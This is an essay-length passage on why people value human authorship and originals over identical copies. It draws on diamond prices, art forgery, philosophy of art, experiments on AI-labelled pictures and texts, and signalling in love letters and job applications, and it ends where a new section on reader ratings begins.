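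Some buyers may also pay more for a natural diamond because they hope to resell it. If a buyer expects to resell a $4,900 natural diamond for $2,000 and an $850 laboratory-grown one for nothing, about half of the $4,050 price difference is money the buyer expects to recover. This buyer need not care about origin, only believe that a future buyer will. Hopes of resale can therefore make a whole market favor natural diamonds even when few people care about origin. Those hopes have been a poor guide lately. *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) reports that natural diamond prices have fallen 51% since their post-pandemic peak.

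The remaining motive, a liking for natural origin itself, has some support from psychology. In *The Meaning of "Natural"*, Paul Rozin (2005) asked American students and other adults to rate how natural various things were before and after a change such as freezing, mixing, adding or removing an ingredient, domestication or genetic engineering. How a thing had been processed affected the ratings more than what it contained. Chemical changes reduced naturalness much more than physical ones. Inserting a gene from another species reduced it most. Domestication reduced it much less, although humans do this too and it changes both the genes and the appearance of a species.

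Rozin's results suggest how people might think about diamonds, although Rozin did not study them. Cutting and polishing are physical changes, so a mined stone can undergo both and still seem natural. A factory-made stone with the same carbon in the same arrangement would seem less natural because of its origin, and improving its chemistry would not change that. However, Rozin measured how natural things seemed, not what people would pay for them, and a couple can agree that a laboratory-grown diamond is less natural and still buy it.

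To measure how much buyers value natural origin alone, a study would need buyers who could never resell the stone, would never be asked about it, and knew that natural diamonds were plentiful. Anything extra they still paid for a natural diamond would be for its origin. Market prices don't isolate that preference, because they also reflect concern for resale value, other people's opinions, and rarity.

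### How far the comparison with writing goes

The most obvious problem with using diamonds to predict the value of human writing is that mined diamonds cost more than laboratory-grown ones, even though no human made them and engineers designed the process that produces the laboratory-grown ones. If people simply paid more for things that humans had made, laboratory-grown diamonds should cost more. The diamond market can support the claim that origin matters, but not the claim that human effort does.

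Mining also takes a lot of human effort, apparently more than growing diamonds does. Golan's estimates imply that a carat of natural rough costs about $93 to produce, against less than $11 for a laboratory-grown one. But mining companies do not seem to think that buyers are paying for the miners' labour. According to The Jerusalem Post, the campaigns led by De Beers, the best-known diamond company, emphasise the stones' rarity and natural imperfections. For buyers with ethical worries, mining is a reason to choose a laboratory-grown diamond instead.

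A preference for natural things doesn't favor the poet either, because neither the poet's printing of the poem nor the AI model's is natural in Rozin's sense. Someone who prefers a natural diamond wants one that nobody made, while a reader who prefers the poet's printing wants a particular kind of maker.

Scarcity, display and resale are three of the four motives that hold up the price of natural diamonds. They are weak or absent for most texts because a publisher can copy a text without limit, while a stone can have only one owner at a time. They matter for signed first editions, but hardly for an ordinary paperback or an e-book. The fourth motive would have to become a liking for human origin, and diamond prices are not evidence of that.

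The argument about price gaps does apply to novels. AI models can produce novels very cheaply, and many sellers can offer them. Suppose AI novels end up selling for one dollar while novels by people still sell for twelve. The eleven-dollar gap would partly reflect how little the AI novels cost to produce, and it could widen even if no reader came to care more about human authors. A reader who values human authorship at ten dollars might still buy the AI novel, because the gap is larger than that.

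Readers would also have to take the author's name on trust. A laboratory can test whether a diamond is natural, and one did so for 8 cents a stone in 2016. But if two printings have identical words, no laboratory can tell from them who chose the words in each. Economists use the term "credence attribute" for a feature that buyers cannot check even after using a product. Human authorship usually remains a credence attribute, while a diamond's natural origin stops being one once someone pays for the test.

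## Why is an original artwork worth more than a perfect copy?

Paintings are a closer comparison for writing than diamonds, because buyers prize the version that a particular person made. In 1937 *The Disciples at Emmaus* sold as a work by the Dutch master Johannes Vermeer. Its value collapsed when it turned out to be by a forger, Han van Meegeren, although the picture had not changed. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, argues that saying buyers want originals because everyone else does fails to explain why anyone valued them in the first place.

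The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two possible reasons in *Art and authenticity* (2012). One is performance, meaning that an original is the result of a creative act and a copy is not. The other is contagion, the belief that an object takes on something of the person who touches it. In five experiments, participants read about an original object that someone had duplicated. Newman and Bloom varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came about. According to an account on the artists' website a-n of a talk by Newman, participants consistently valued duplicates less than originals only when the objects were artworks.

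### The act of making

In one of the experiments that Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Newman and Bloom told half of them that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and the other half that one artist had deliberately copied the other's painting. They told everyone that only one of each painting existed. People who heard about a coincidence tended to give the two paintings similar values. Those who heard about the copying gave the copy an especially low value and the original an especially high one.

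Newman and Bloom's experiment is close to a fixed-text design, because the pictures stayed the same and only the story about them changed. It also removes some of the motives that complicate the diamond market, since both canvases were one of a kind and a person had painted each. Effort is an unlikely explanation, because copying a landscape can take as long as composing one, although participants may have assumed that the copyist had an easier time. The main difference is that the copyist made fewer choices, since someone else had already decided the viewpoint and composition.

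Price estimates are weak evidence of how much people value originality. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, note that people who estimate a painting's price may be guessing what others would pay rather than judging how good it is as art. Someone who sees no merit in originality could still price the copy low because they know how collectors behave.

### Touch or control?

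Newman and Bloom's last experiment tested how a maker's touch affects an object's value. They had 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture, working either largely by hand or with machinery doing much of the work. People valued the sculpture much more highly when it was made largely by hand, but the difference was far smaller for the furniture. The effect of touch was also much larger when the sculptor made a single piece rather than 100.

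In *The duality of art*, Newman (2013) reports that participants valued artworks more when the artist had more physical contact with them, even when the total effort was the same. Participants also thought a reproduction made by the artist's assistant, with permission, was worth substantially less than one made by the artist. Newman compares these results with the finding that people would refuse to wear a sweater that Hitler had touched. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a later study in which people were less willing to regard a duplicate as a continuation of the original for an artwork than for a tool. They were more willing if the artist had made the duplicate.

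But an artist who hands the work to an assistant or a machine gives up some control as well as contact. In *The mind in the object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) think people value the control, and that an artwork is precious when its maker controlled how a personal expression took physical form in a particular object. They give the example of *Soda Can*, a marble sculpture by Robin Antar. If the artist made three different clay models and had machines carve each one in marble, all three sculptures would keep their value, even though the artist had touched none of them. If the machines carved all three from a single clay model, the sculptures would be worth less because they would repeat one expression. The researchers ran six experiments and concluded that neither touch nor creative performance could explain their results.

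They also imagined a computer program that generates new designs that experts cannot tell from Mondrian's own. They expected people to value the program's designs less, even though each one would be unique. Unlike the covered-bridge experiment, this example separates whether a design is original from whether a person made it.

A museum study suggests that people can feel an artist's presence in things the artist never touched. Liao and colleagues surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries in Leeds. Perry designed the tapestries in Photoshop, and computer-operated looms in Belgium wove them in editions of eight, taking about five hours per tapestry. Visitors tended to agree that each tapestry contained "the true essence of Grayson Perry", with average ratings of around five out of seven on a set of similar statements. The more strongly they agreed, the higher they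 rated the tapestries' artistic quality. Believing that the tapestries were unique or rare made no clear difference to the quality ratings in the museum, though it did when 199 Americans rated pictures of the tapestries online.

Liao and colleagues tried to change visitors' beliefs by telling half of them about the looms before they gave their ratings and the other half afterwards. This barely worked, partly because some visitors leafed back and forth through the questionnaire. The link between essence and quality is therefore only a correlation, and visitors who loved a tapestry may have been more willing to agree with a grand statement about it. But the visitors rated artistic quality rather than price, which answers one objection to Newman and Bloom.

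### Children and the copying machine

Children also prefer some originals to copies, and they are unlikely to be thinking about what collectors would pay. *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (Hood and Bloom, 2008) reports two studies in which children saw a machine that could apparently copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy or blanket they slept with, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back afterwards. Children were more willing to accept a duplicate of a toy they liked but were not attached to in the same way.

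In the other study, children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy. With another kind of valuable object, they did not prefer the original. Hood and Bloom conclude that children become attached to individual things, independently of any property they can perceive.

These studies show that an object's history can matter to people who know nothing about art, but they are not evidence that its maker matters. A child's bear probably came from a factory, and the Queen had owned the object but not made it. Similarly, a new copy would not replace a battered paperback that a reader has kept since childhood, but the reason has nothing to do with who wrote the novel.

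### Is forgery an aesthetic fault?

The experiments measure what people prefer, but some of those preferences could be mistakes. The philosopher Alfred Lessing thought many were. In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), he starts from two premises: a painting's aesthetic merits are the ones a viewer can find by looking at it, and nobody can see, in a good enough forgery, that Vermeer did not paint it. If both are true, being a forgery takes nothing away from a painting's aesthetic merit. A critic who praised *The Disciples at Emmaus* as beautiful in 1937 then had no reason to withdraw the praise after learning it was a forgery.

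Lessing agreed that the painting had a fault, which was its lack of originality. Vermeer had found a new way to paint in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren merely repeated it in the twentieth. Lessing considered originality a matter of art history rather than beauty, so he accepted that people may admire Vermeer more than van Meegeren, but not that they should find the forgery uglier.

Denis Dutton, another philosopher, rejected Lessing's starting point. He argued that every work of art, even a painting, is the end point of a performance. Appreciating a performance partly means judging what the performer achieved, given the means and the difficulties. That achievement depends on how the work came about, so a viewer who is wrong about its origin cannot fully appreciate it. Dutton compared this to hearing a dazzlingly fast piano recording. If a sound engineer had sped up the tape, the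 notes would be just as fast, but the pianist would not have achieved what the listener admired.

Dutton's argument concerns what an artist achieves, not how hard the artist works. An improviser who plays something brilliant without effort has achieved more than a student who practises the same piece for months and plays it badly. Dutton's argument is also closer than Lessing's to what Liao and colleagues describe as the dominant view in philosophy, that artists' intentions and achievements affect how good a work is.

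However, Dutton's account explains why a forgery loses value when it is exposed better than it explains why an honest copy sells for so little. A perfect, openly labelled replica of a Vermeer shows all of his decisions about light and composition, so a viewer can admire his achievement by looking at the replica. Some other factor is needed to explain why the original still costs vastly more, such as its contact with the painter, its scarcity or the prospect of resale.

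### Why copying a book is different

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) explains why this gap between the original and the honest copy hardly exists for books. Goodman called an art autographic if even the most exact duplicate of a work does not count as genuine, as with painting. In an allographic art, such as literature, anything that meets the work's specification is a genuine instance of it. A text is specified by its sequence of letters, spaces and punctuation marks, so any copy of Thomas Gray's "Elegy" with the right sequence is the poem itself and cannot be a fake.

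Goodman also had an answer to Lessing, but it doesn't work for texts. Even if a viewer cannot tell a Rembrandt from a perfect copy today, knowing that they are two different objects gives the viewer a reason to look harder, and with practice a difference may appear. Van Meegeren's paintings fooled experts in the 1930s, but they became fairly easy to tell from Vermeers once critics knew which ones were his. Practice won't help a reader comparing two identical printings of a poem, because the words are the same.

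Ordinary people seem to share part of Goodman's distinction. Marsh and Hick (2014), in *Beliefs about Experiencing and Destroying Art*, asked 32 people to imagine that someone had destroyed the original of a famous work but copies survived. All but one said that Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* would still exist without its manuscript, and everyone said the same of a poem by Dylan Thomas. Only 63% thought the *Mona Lisa* would still exist, and only 53% thought Michelangelo's *David* would. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their ability to experience the work from what remained at about 92 for literature and music and 71 for the painting and the sculpture.

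Marsh and Hick conclude that contagion through the artist's touch is not enough to make an original special. Shakespeare handled his manuscripts as closely as Monet handled a canvas, so if touch were enough, people should mourn a lost manuscript as they would a lost painting. The sample was small and all the works were famous. More than half of the participants thought the *Mona Lisa* could survive the loss of the actual painting, which fits poorly with Goodman's view.

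Of Newman and Bloom's two causes, physical contact with the artist mostly doesn't apply to writing. The poet has touched neither the printed copy of their own poem nor that of the AI model's, so a taste for contact can only raise the price of manuscripts and signed copies. The other cause, the achievement of creating the work, still applies, because somebody had to compose the poem and every correct copy displays that achievement equally well. Kreuzbauer and colleagues' idea of control would partly apply, since a poet decides what every copy says. But their theory also requires the expression to take form in one object, which is impossible with a print run.

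Under Goodman's distinction, nobody can forge a copy of Gray's "Elegy", because any accurate copy is genuine. But someone can still commit fraud by writing a new poem and passing it off as Gray's. A publisher who credits an AI model's poem to a human poet misleads readers in the same way, about whose achievement the poem is.

### Pierre Menard

Jorge Luis Borges's story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*" (1939) is the classic test case for identical words with different authors. Menard, a fictional French writer of the early twentieth century, sets out to compose *Don Quixote* without copying it. After years of work and thousands of discarded pages, he produces two chapters and part of a third that match Cervantes's Spanish word for word.

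The story's narrator, an admirer of Menard, finds the new version much richer. When Cervantes calls truth the daughter of history, the narrator takes it as a rhetorical flourish. When Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, writes the same phrase, the narrator reads it as a startling claim that history creates truth. The narrator also thinks Cervantes handles the ordinary Spanish of his day with ease, while Menard's prose is archaic and a little affected.

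Philosophers have used these comparisons to argue that a literary work must be more than its words. The two texts are identical, but one is archaic in style and the other is not. A single work cannot be both, so Cervantes and Menard must have written different works. Goodman and Catherine Elgin later replied that Menard had only produced another copy of Cervantes's text, and that there is one work, which readers can interpret in more than one way.

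Borges was partly making fun of critics, so the narrator's enthusiasm proves little. But either reading of the story creates a difficulty for fixed-text experiments, because the same words can mean different things under different names. Suppose a poem contains the line "I buried my father in April". The line may report a death if the poem carries a poet's name, but not if it carries an AI model's name, because the model had no father. A reader who prefers the version with the poet's name may be responding to this difference in meaning, rather than placing extra value on human authorship as such. In terms of the sum $Q + E + P$, the label changes what the reader expects from the words and how it feels to read them.

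Menard also shows how much achievement can differ from effort. He chose every word himself and, according to the narrator, worked much harder on each page than Cervantes did. Many readers would still say that he added almost nothing to literature. Dutton could agree with them, or could say that arriving at those words in the twentieth century was an astonishing feat, and the story doesn't settle which view is right.

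### Pictures labelled as AI-made

Researchers have used AI labels to test whether people value a picture less when they think AI made it. Columbia Business School describes an early set of these experiments, in which C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar (2023) used 28 images. Half were lesser-known works by artists such as Paul Gauguin and Andy Warhol, and the rest were AI imitations of those styles. Participants generally could not tell which were which. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, people judged pictures with an AI label to be less creative, less laborious to make and less valuable. In one comparison, their estimates of value were as much as 62% lower for pictures labeled as AI-made.

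In several of the experiments, people valued the first painting they saw less if it carried an AI label, before they had anything to compare it with. The 62% figure comes from this kind of first-painting comparison. The claim in Columbia's summary that people favoured the human label only when they also saw AI-labelled work is therefore too strong. Without a direct comparison, the label did largely stop affecting how the pictures looked to people, such as how colourful or complex they found them. Those participants thought the AI-labelled painting was worth less money but mostly did not see it differently, which fits Lessing's view.

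Neef and colleagues tested whether the bias against AI art depends on comparison. Earlier studies had usually found the bias when the same people saw both labels, but usually not when each person saw only one. The researchers showed 952 people in Germany the same set of digital pictures, all made by an image generator. One group saw only AI labels and another saw only human labels, and these two groups gave almost the same ratings. Two other groups saw a mixture of labels. They were more inclined to buy the human-labelled pictures, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also tended to find them more attractive.

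The AI-labelled pictures did no worse when mixed with human-labelled ones than on their own. The small gap between the two arose because the human-labelled pictures did better in the mixture. Neef and colleagues therefore call it a bias in favour of people rather than against AI.

Horton's and Neef's results still differ for people who see a single label, perhaps because the studies asked different questions. Horton and colleagues asked what a gallery should charge, and participants also thought that the AI-labelled paintings had taken less time to make. Estimating a price encourages people to think about production costs and other buyers, as Liao and colleagues warned. Neef and colleagues asked people whether they would buy a picture and how attractive it was. Showing people both labels is also a problem, because they can guess what the experiment is about and may answer accordingly. However,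 customers also see both labels in a shop that sells both kinds of work.

Labels may also affect emotions that attractiveness ratings don't measure. In five studies reported by Columbia Business School, Rebecca Ponce de Leon and Michael White showed people identical artworks or poems labeled as made by a human or by AI, in settings that included art museums and a corporate lobby. People felt less awe and empathy when they believed AI had made the work. In some cases, they were also less likely to donate money after seeing pictures of hardship, such as disaster survivors, if they believed the pictures were AI-made.

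Ponce de Leon and White think viewers stop searching for meaning when they believe nobody put any there. If so, the AI label lowers $E$, the enjoyment that comes with knowing the origin, much as learning about the vinegar may have changed the taste of the beer. The label might lower $E$ only because people look less carefully. A viewer persuaded to study the AI-labelled picture for as long as the other one might feel just as much awe.

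Van Hees and colleagues (2025) observe that most of this research examines the effect of knowing who made a picture. Chen and colleagues analysed a 2024 online test in which no labels showed who made the pictures. For all 50 pictures, including the AI-generated ones, people who loved the picture were more likely to believe that a person made it. Chen and colleagues suggest that some people who are moved by a picture conclude that there must be a mind behind it.

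Even among respondents with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% of favourites were AI-generated, compared with 60% among those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of respondents chose an AI-generated favourite and believed that a person had made it. Their position was similar to that of the admirers of *The Disciples at Emmaus* in 1937. The test did not measure whether they liked their favourite less after learning that AI had made it, which is the point on which Lessing and Dutton disagree.

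## Why does it matter who wrote a love letter?

Someone who opens a love letter mainly wants to know what the sender feels, and a clumsy letter can show that as well as an elegant one. A painting is different, because a viewer may admire it for what the painter achieved. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins recalls a character in George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida* who jokes about a machine that turns out love letters without effort, then asks whether they would mean anything. The answer depends on how a letter can reveal a feeling, since anybody can write "I love you".

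### A letter as proof

Economists call an act a costly signal if it reveals something about a person because others would not find it worth doing. Suppose half of a woman's suitors care about her. Pleasing her with a letter is worth 10 to each suitor who cares and 3 to each of the others. Writing a good letter takes resources worth 5 to any of them, mostly time.

| Suitor | Value of pleasing her | Net gain if writing costs 5 | Net gain if writing costs 1 |
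|---|---|---|---|
| Cares | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Does not care | 3 | −2 | 2 |

When writing a letter costs 5, only suitors who care gain by writing one, so a letter proves that its sender cares, even if it is unoriginal or badly phrased. Any cost between 3 and 10 would separate the suitors who care from those who don't.

Now suppose an AI model can write an equally good letter, which cuts the cost to 1. Every suitor gains by sending one. If $a$ is the share of caring suitors who write and $b$ is the share of the others who do, the chance that a letter comes from someone who cares is

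$$P(\text{cares} \mid \text{letter}) = \frac{0.5a}{0.5a + 0.5b}$$

At the old cost, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the chance is 100%. At the new cost, $a = b = 1$, so the chance is 50%, the same as the woman believed before she opened the envelope.

The suitors who care may lose as well. Suppose a letter she only half believes pleases her half as much, so sending it is worth 5 to a caring suitor and 1.5 to the others. Both amounts still exceed the effort of sending one, which is 1, so everyone still writes. A caring suitor now gains 4, compared with 5 when letters took more effort. Spending an evening writing his own letter wouldn't help him, because she couldn't tell it from the rest.

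This woman cares about a letter's origin but not its prose, so she is not using origin to guess at quality. Nor does she value a suitor's writing the letter himself for its own sake, because if she could learn his feelings some other way, she would no longer care who wrote it. By contrast, a wife whose husband has proved his love for forty years learns almost nothing new from his anniversary letter. If she would still rather he wrote it himself, she has a process preference.

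The example assumes readers know that letters now take little effort to write, but in practice they seem slow to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. Such readers would keep treating every letter as proof of love even if half the suitors were feigning it.

### What happened to job applications

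Employers who hire strangers online have much the same problem as the woman with the suitors, and their choices are recorded. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs from 2021 to 2024 on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term work. Workers applied by naming a price and writing a short proposal, much like a cover letter. Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score more than a million proposals, mostly for signs that the worker had read and understood the particular job.

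Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $25.67 price cut. For jobs posted after late March 2024, when the website had its own AI writing tool, the same improvement helped as much as a $14.85 price cut.

Before ChatGPT, the employers clearly favoured tailored proposals, but Galdin and Silbert found no significant demand for general merits such as clear English and a professional tone. Employers seem to have valued tailoring for what it revealed about the worker. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average application took only about a minute and a half.

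After AI made it easy to tailor proposals, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted a good result. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer had lower scores. Workers who spent more time on their proposals still did better on the job, but employers could not see how much time anyone had spent. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without informative proposals, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

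Comparing two periods can confuse one cause with another. For example, the average number of applications per job more than doubled, so employers may have read each one less carefully. To separate the causes, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the fact that the same website gave its tool to only some workers. They found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the tool arrived, and by more among experienced employers. Employers then relied more on workers' job histories, which AI had not made easier to acquire. Some estimates of the damage are smaller. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%.

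Readers who know that some letters take little effort to write may put more value on those that take a lot. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants used AI placed greater value on good cover letters written by people. A recruiter who only wanted to find the best applicant would do the same, so this doesn't show that recruiters prefer human writing for its own sake.

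### What people think of those who outsource a message

The recipient of a personal message can also feel let down, which is hardly a concern with a bid for a coding job. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett on how people see those who hand tasks to an AI model. The studies had 3,935 British participants and covered tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

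Participants often thought worse of people who used AI, especially for the personal tasks, where they saw the user as lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy. This held even when the user finished the writing themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and was open about it. Participants also thought less of the work. Claessens and colleagues conclude that low effort matters partly because it suggests that the person doesn't care much about the task, and the woman reasons about her suitors in the same way.

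Other results suggest that care matters more than labour. *Made in the Image of the Creator* (2026) compares creative work done with and without AI help. How much of the creator's passion and attachment people perceived in the work accounted for over half of the gap in how authentic the two kinds seemed, significantly more than perceived effort did. As with handmade soap, though, people who already find a work authentic may be more likely to see love in it.

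Labelling a message as written with AI seems to weaken it as evidence of the sender's character, rather than make readers dislike the sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this by including boasts and accusations as well as thanks and apologies. If readers simply disliked AI users, the label should have made every sender seem less warm, but it did not. Participants also suggested why the sender, a man called John, had used AI. In 73 cases they thought he needed help finding the words, and in only 9 did they think he had little regard for the recipient.

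How readers judge an author for using AI depends on the kind of message. Nakano and colleagues showed readers 18 texts of six kinds and told them what share of each was AI's. AI had in fact written all of them, so the disclosed share did not reflect any difference in the writing. At any given share, the author's likability fell 3.8 points further, on a scale spanning 42 points, for social letters than for descriptive texts such as an encyclopaedia entry. Trustworthiness fell 2.0 points further on a 36-point scale. Perceived competence fell less for the letters than for the descriptive texts, so readers were not mainly marking down the letter-writers' ability.

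Even a little AI help could put readers off. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had supplied 10% of it. Another, commenting on a letter to a friend in hospital, said they had only wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice".

Most of these participants were judging strangers, whereas a real recipient knows the sender and can weigh the letter against the sender's past behavior. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) draws on online accounts of AI in romantic messages. When partners learned about the AI, bad reactions far outnumbered good ones. The good and bad reactions differed mostly in whether the partner saw using AI as a sign of care or as handing off something the sender should have said personally.

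In interviews reported in *From Content to Strategy* (2026), by contrast, most interviewees took another person's use of AI as a sign of real effort. One almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI model how to talk to her. All the interviewees used AI for such advice themselves, which probably made them lenient. But the daughter's reaction also makes sense because a mother who did not care would not have made the effort to ask for advice. Asking was therefore evidence that she cared, whoever supplied the words.

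### Sympathy from a stranger

In experiments on empathy, people receive a reply about something that happened to them, which puts them closer to the position of a letter's recipient. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who the recipient thought wrote it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two kinds of reply scored equally when labelled accurately, because the benefit of AI's better wording and the penalty for being labelled as AI roughly cancelled out.

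*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one, people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply, which they were told came from either another participant or an AI model. AI wrote every reply, which removed any difference in wording between the two groups. People rated the replies as more empathic when they believed a person had written them, by about a third of a standard deviation. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with a different AI model and found a gap of nearly half a standard deviation among 272 people.

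The gap depended on what the reply offered. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care* explains that Rubin and colleagues had the AI model stress either understanding, shared feeling or concern. Replies that stressed understanding scored almost the same under both labels, but those that stressed shared feeling or concern scored higher when people thought a person had written them. Readers can check from the words whether a reply shows understanding of the problem, but "My heart aches for you" is a claim about the sender, and readers who think an AI model has no feelings will take it as false when an AI model sends it.

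Some participants chose to wait for a person to read their story, even though they would get no reply. They can't have been hoping for better wording, so they must have wanted a person's attention. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for a human response, though that is easy to say in an experiment. A later study, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), found what its title describes, which is hard to explain if people choose a correspondent only for the quality of the replies.

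Labels also change how people behave towards their correspondent. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), AI's messages created more closeness than human ones, but only when participants thought a person had sent them. Those who expected to talk to an AI model wrote shorter replies, so they may have felt less close partly because they put less into the conversation.

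### Is an AI-written letter testimony?

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, TsviBT argues that the thoughts behind a letter matter even if another letter contains the same words and the reader sees only those words. How a reader should interpret a text, and treat the person who published it, depends on the process that produced it. People who exchange words care, perhaps mainly, about the mind the words came from. In TsviBT's view, AI text, at least as of 2025, lacks the mental elements behind human writing, so it cannot serve the purpose of human communication, and nobody should share it as though someone had written it.

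If a suitor writes "I was afraid you would say no" himself, the reader can ask when he was afraid and expect an answer. If he took the line from an AI model, he may have chosen it only because it sounded right. It could still be true, since AI models produce plausible confessions and some people who send one will have felt that way. But the reader wants to know whether he would have said it unprompted, and she can't learn that from a confession any suitor could get on request.

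The argument about love letters does not depend on whether AI models have a mental life. If a model felt something while writing the letter, the feeling would be the model's, not the suitor's.

One reply to the post is that its argument applies too widely. A poet may write a sonnet alone, look up synonyms for "autumn" in a thesaurus, splice together dozens of poor computer-made sonnets, or generate thousands and publish just one. On this view, all four methods express the poet about equally if they lead to the same sonnet, because the poet's judgment produced it. Anyone who dismisses the last method would have to look down on using a thesaurus too.

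By a rough calculation, someone who picks one sonnet from thousands of drafts still leaves most of the wording to the AI model. Picking one from 1,000 takes as much information as answering about ten yes-or-no questions, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. Suppose a poet writing a 110-word sonnet chooses each word from only eight that would fit. Those choices amount to three yes-or-no questions per word, or 330 in all. To settle as much by picking, the poet would need $2^{330}$ drafts, far more than anyone could read.

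But most of those 330 answers may not interest the person who receives the sonnet. A suitor who rejects 999 sonnets that praise her eyes and keeps the one about her temper has told her something, even though he wrote none of it. At half a minute each, reading 1,000 sonnets takes more than eight hours, probably longer than he would have needed to write a passable one. That effort could make his choice better evidence of his feelings than a letter he dashed off himself, but she usually has no way of knowing about it and may reasonably suspect that he took the first draft.

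### The hired poet

Most comparisons between a letter written by the sender and one written by an AI model change two things at once, because the AI letter has no human author and the sender did not write it. A letter by a human ghostwriter separates the two, since it has a human author other than the sender.

In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* (1897), Roxane comes to love Christian for his letters, which Cyrano has secretly written. A person chose every word, the prose is excellent and the love in the letters is real, but the two men still deceive Roxane because that love is Cyrano's. If she would mind this as much as if an AI model had written the letters for Christian, then she cares whether the sender wrote them, not whether a human did.

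| Letter | A person chose the words | The sender chose the words | The sender is open about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly by a friend or hired poet | Yes | No | No |
| Secretly by AI | No | No | No |
| Printed greeting card | Yes | No | Yes |
| Openly by AI | No | No | Yes |

*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments that cover most of these cases. Participants imagined sending heartfelt messages to people close to them. They felt guilty about passing off an AI model's words as their own, and just as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message, but they felt no guilt about sending a card with a printed message. Givi and colleagues conclude that dishonesty caused the guilt.

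Guilt is what the sender feels, however, and the recipient may mind something else. Claessens and colleagues found that people judged AI users harshly even when the users were honest about it, so openness does not remove the whole penalty. A recipient may forgive the deceit and still be disappointed that the sender did not choose the words. A printed card doesn't cause this disappointment because nobody expects the buyer to have written the verse. A direct test would give recipients the same letter but vary whether they were told that their partner, a hired poet or an AI model wrote it.

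That test could also show whether a letter matters only for what the suitor gives up to send it. A suitor who pays a poet the equivalent of 5 has given the same proof as one who spends the evening writing. If the woman knows the fee and is still disappointed, she must want something that money cannot prove, such as his attention to her or his own account of what he feels. *The Machine Speaks* (2024) is about what happens to people's self-knowledge and relationships when they let machines speak for them. A suitor may find out why he loves someone by struggling to say it, and he misses that chance whether he hires a poet or uses ChatGPT.

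### Novels and manuals by strangers

Little of this applies to a dishwasher manual, whose reader wants correct instructions and does not wonder what the writer feels. A text about the world can be useful whoever wrote it, if it is accurate and someone has checked it. But readers' beliefs about who wrote it may still affect how much they trust it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports that people rated advice as less reliable and less empathic when they believed AI had written it, both by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They found it just as easy to understand. They seem to have judged its reliability partly by its supposed source, since patients cannot easily check medical advice themselves.

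The comments that Nakano and colleagues collected show a similar divide. After reading social letters, people complained of lost sincerity 22 times and of lost credibility 7 times. After reading descriptive texts, they complained of lost sincerity 7 times and of lost credibility 39 times.

A reader doesn't expect a novelist they have never met to care about them in particular, so reading a novel has no close equivalent to the disappointment of the woman with the suitors. If a hired poet's letter would disappoint her as much as an AI model's, her case isn't evidence of a general preference for human authors, because the poet would satisfy that preference. A memoir is closer to a love letter, since readers take it as the writer's testimony about the writer's own life.

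The signalling argument applies to novels better than the personal feelings do, because readers, like the employers on Freelancer.com, are dealing with strangers. A novel that took two years to write shows that someone thought the story was worth the time. Producing a novel of the same length with an AI model takes so little time and effort that the novel's existence shows almost nothing. A reader could regret losing that evidence without valuing human work for its own sake, and might rely on a trusted reviewer instead, much as the employers relied on job histories.

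Readers of fiction may also want effort and independence from an author, besides affection or proof of quality. When Nakano and colleagues told readers how much AI had contributed to two passages of fiction and a prose poem, 24 comments complained about the author's lack of effort and independence, compared with 8 about lost sincerity.

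## Do readers rate a text lower when told an AI wrote it?

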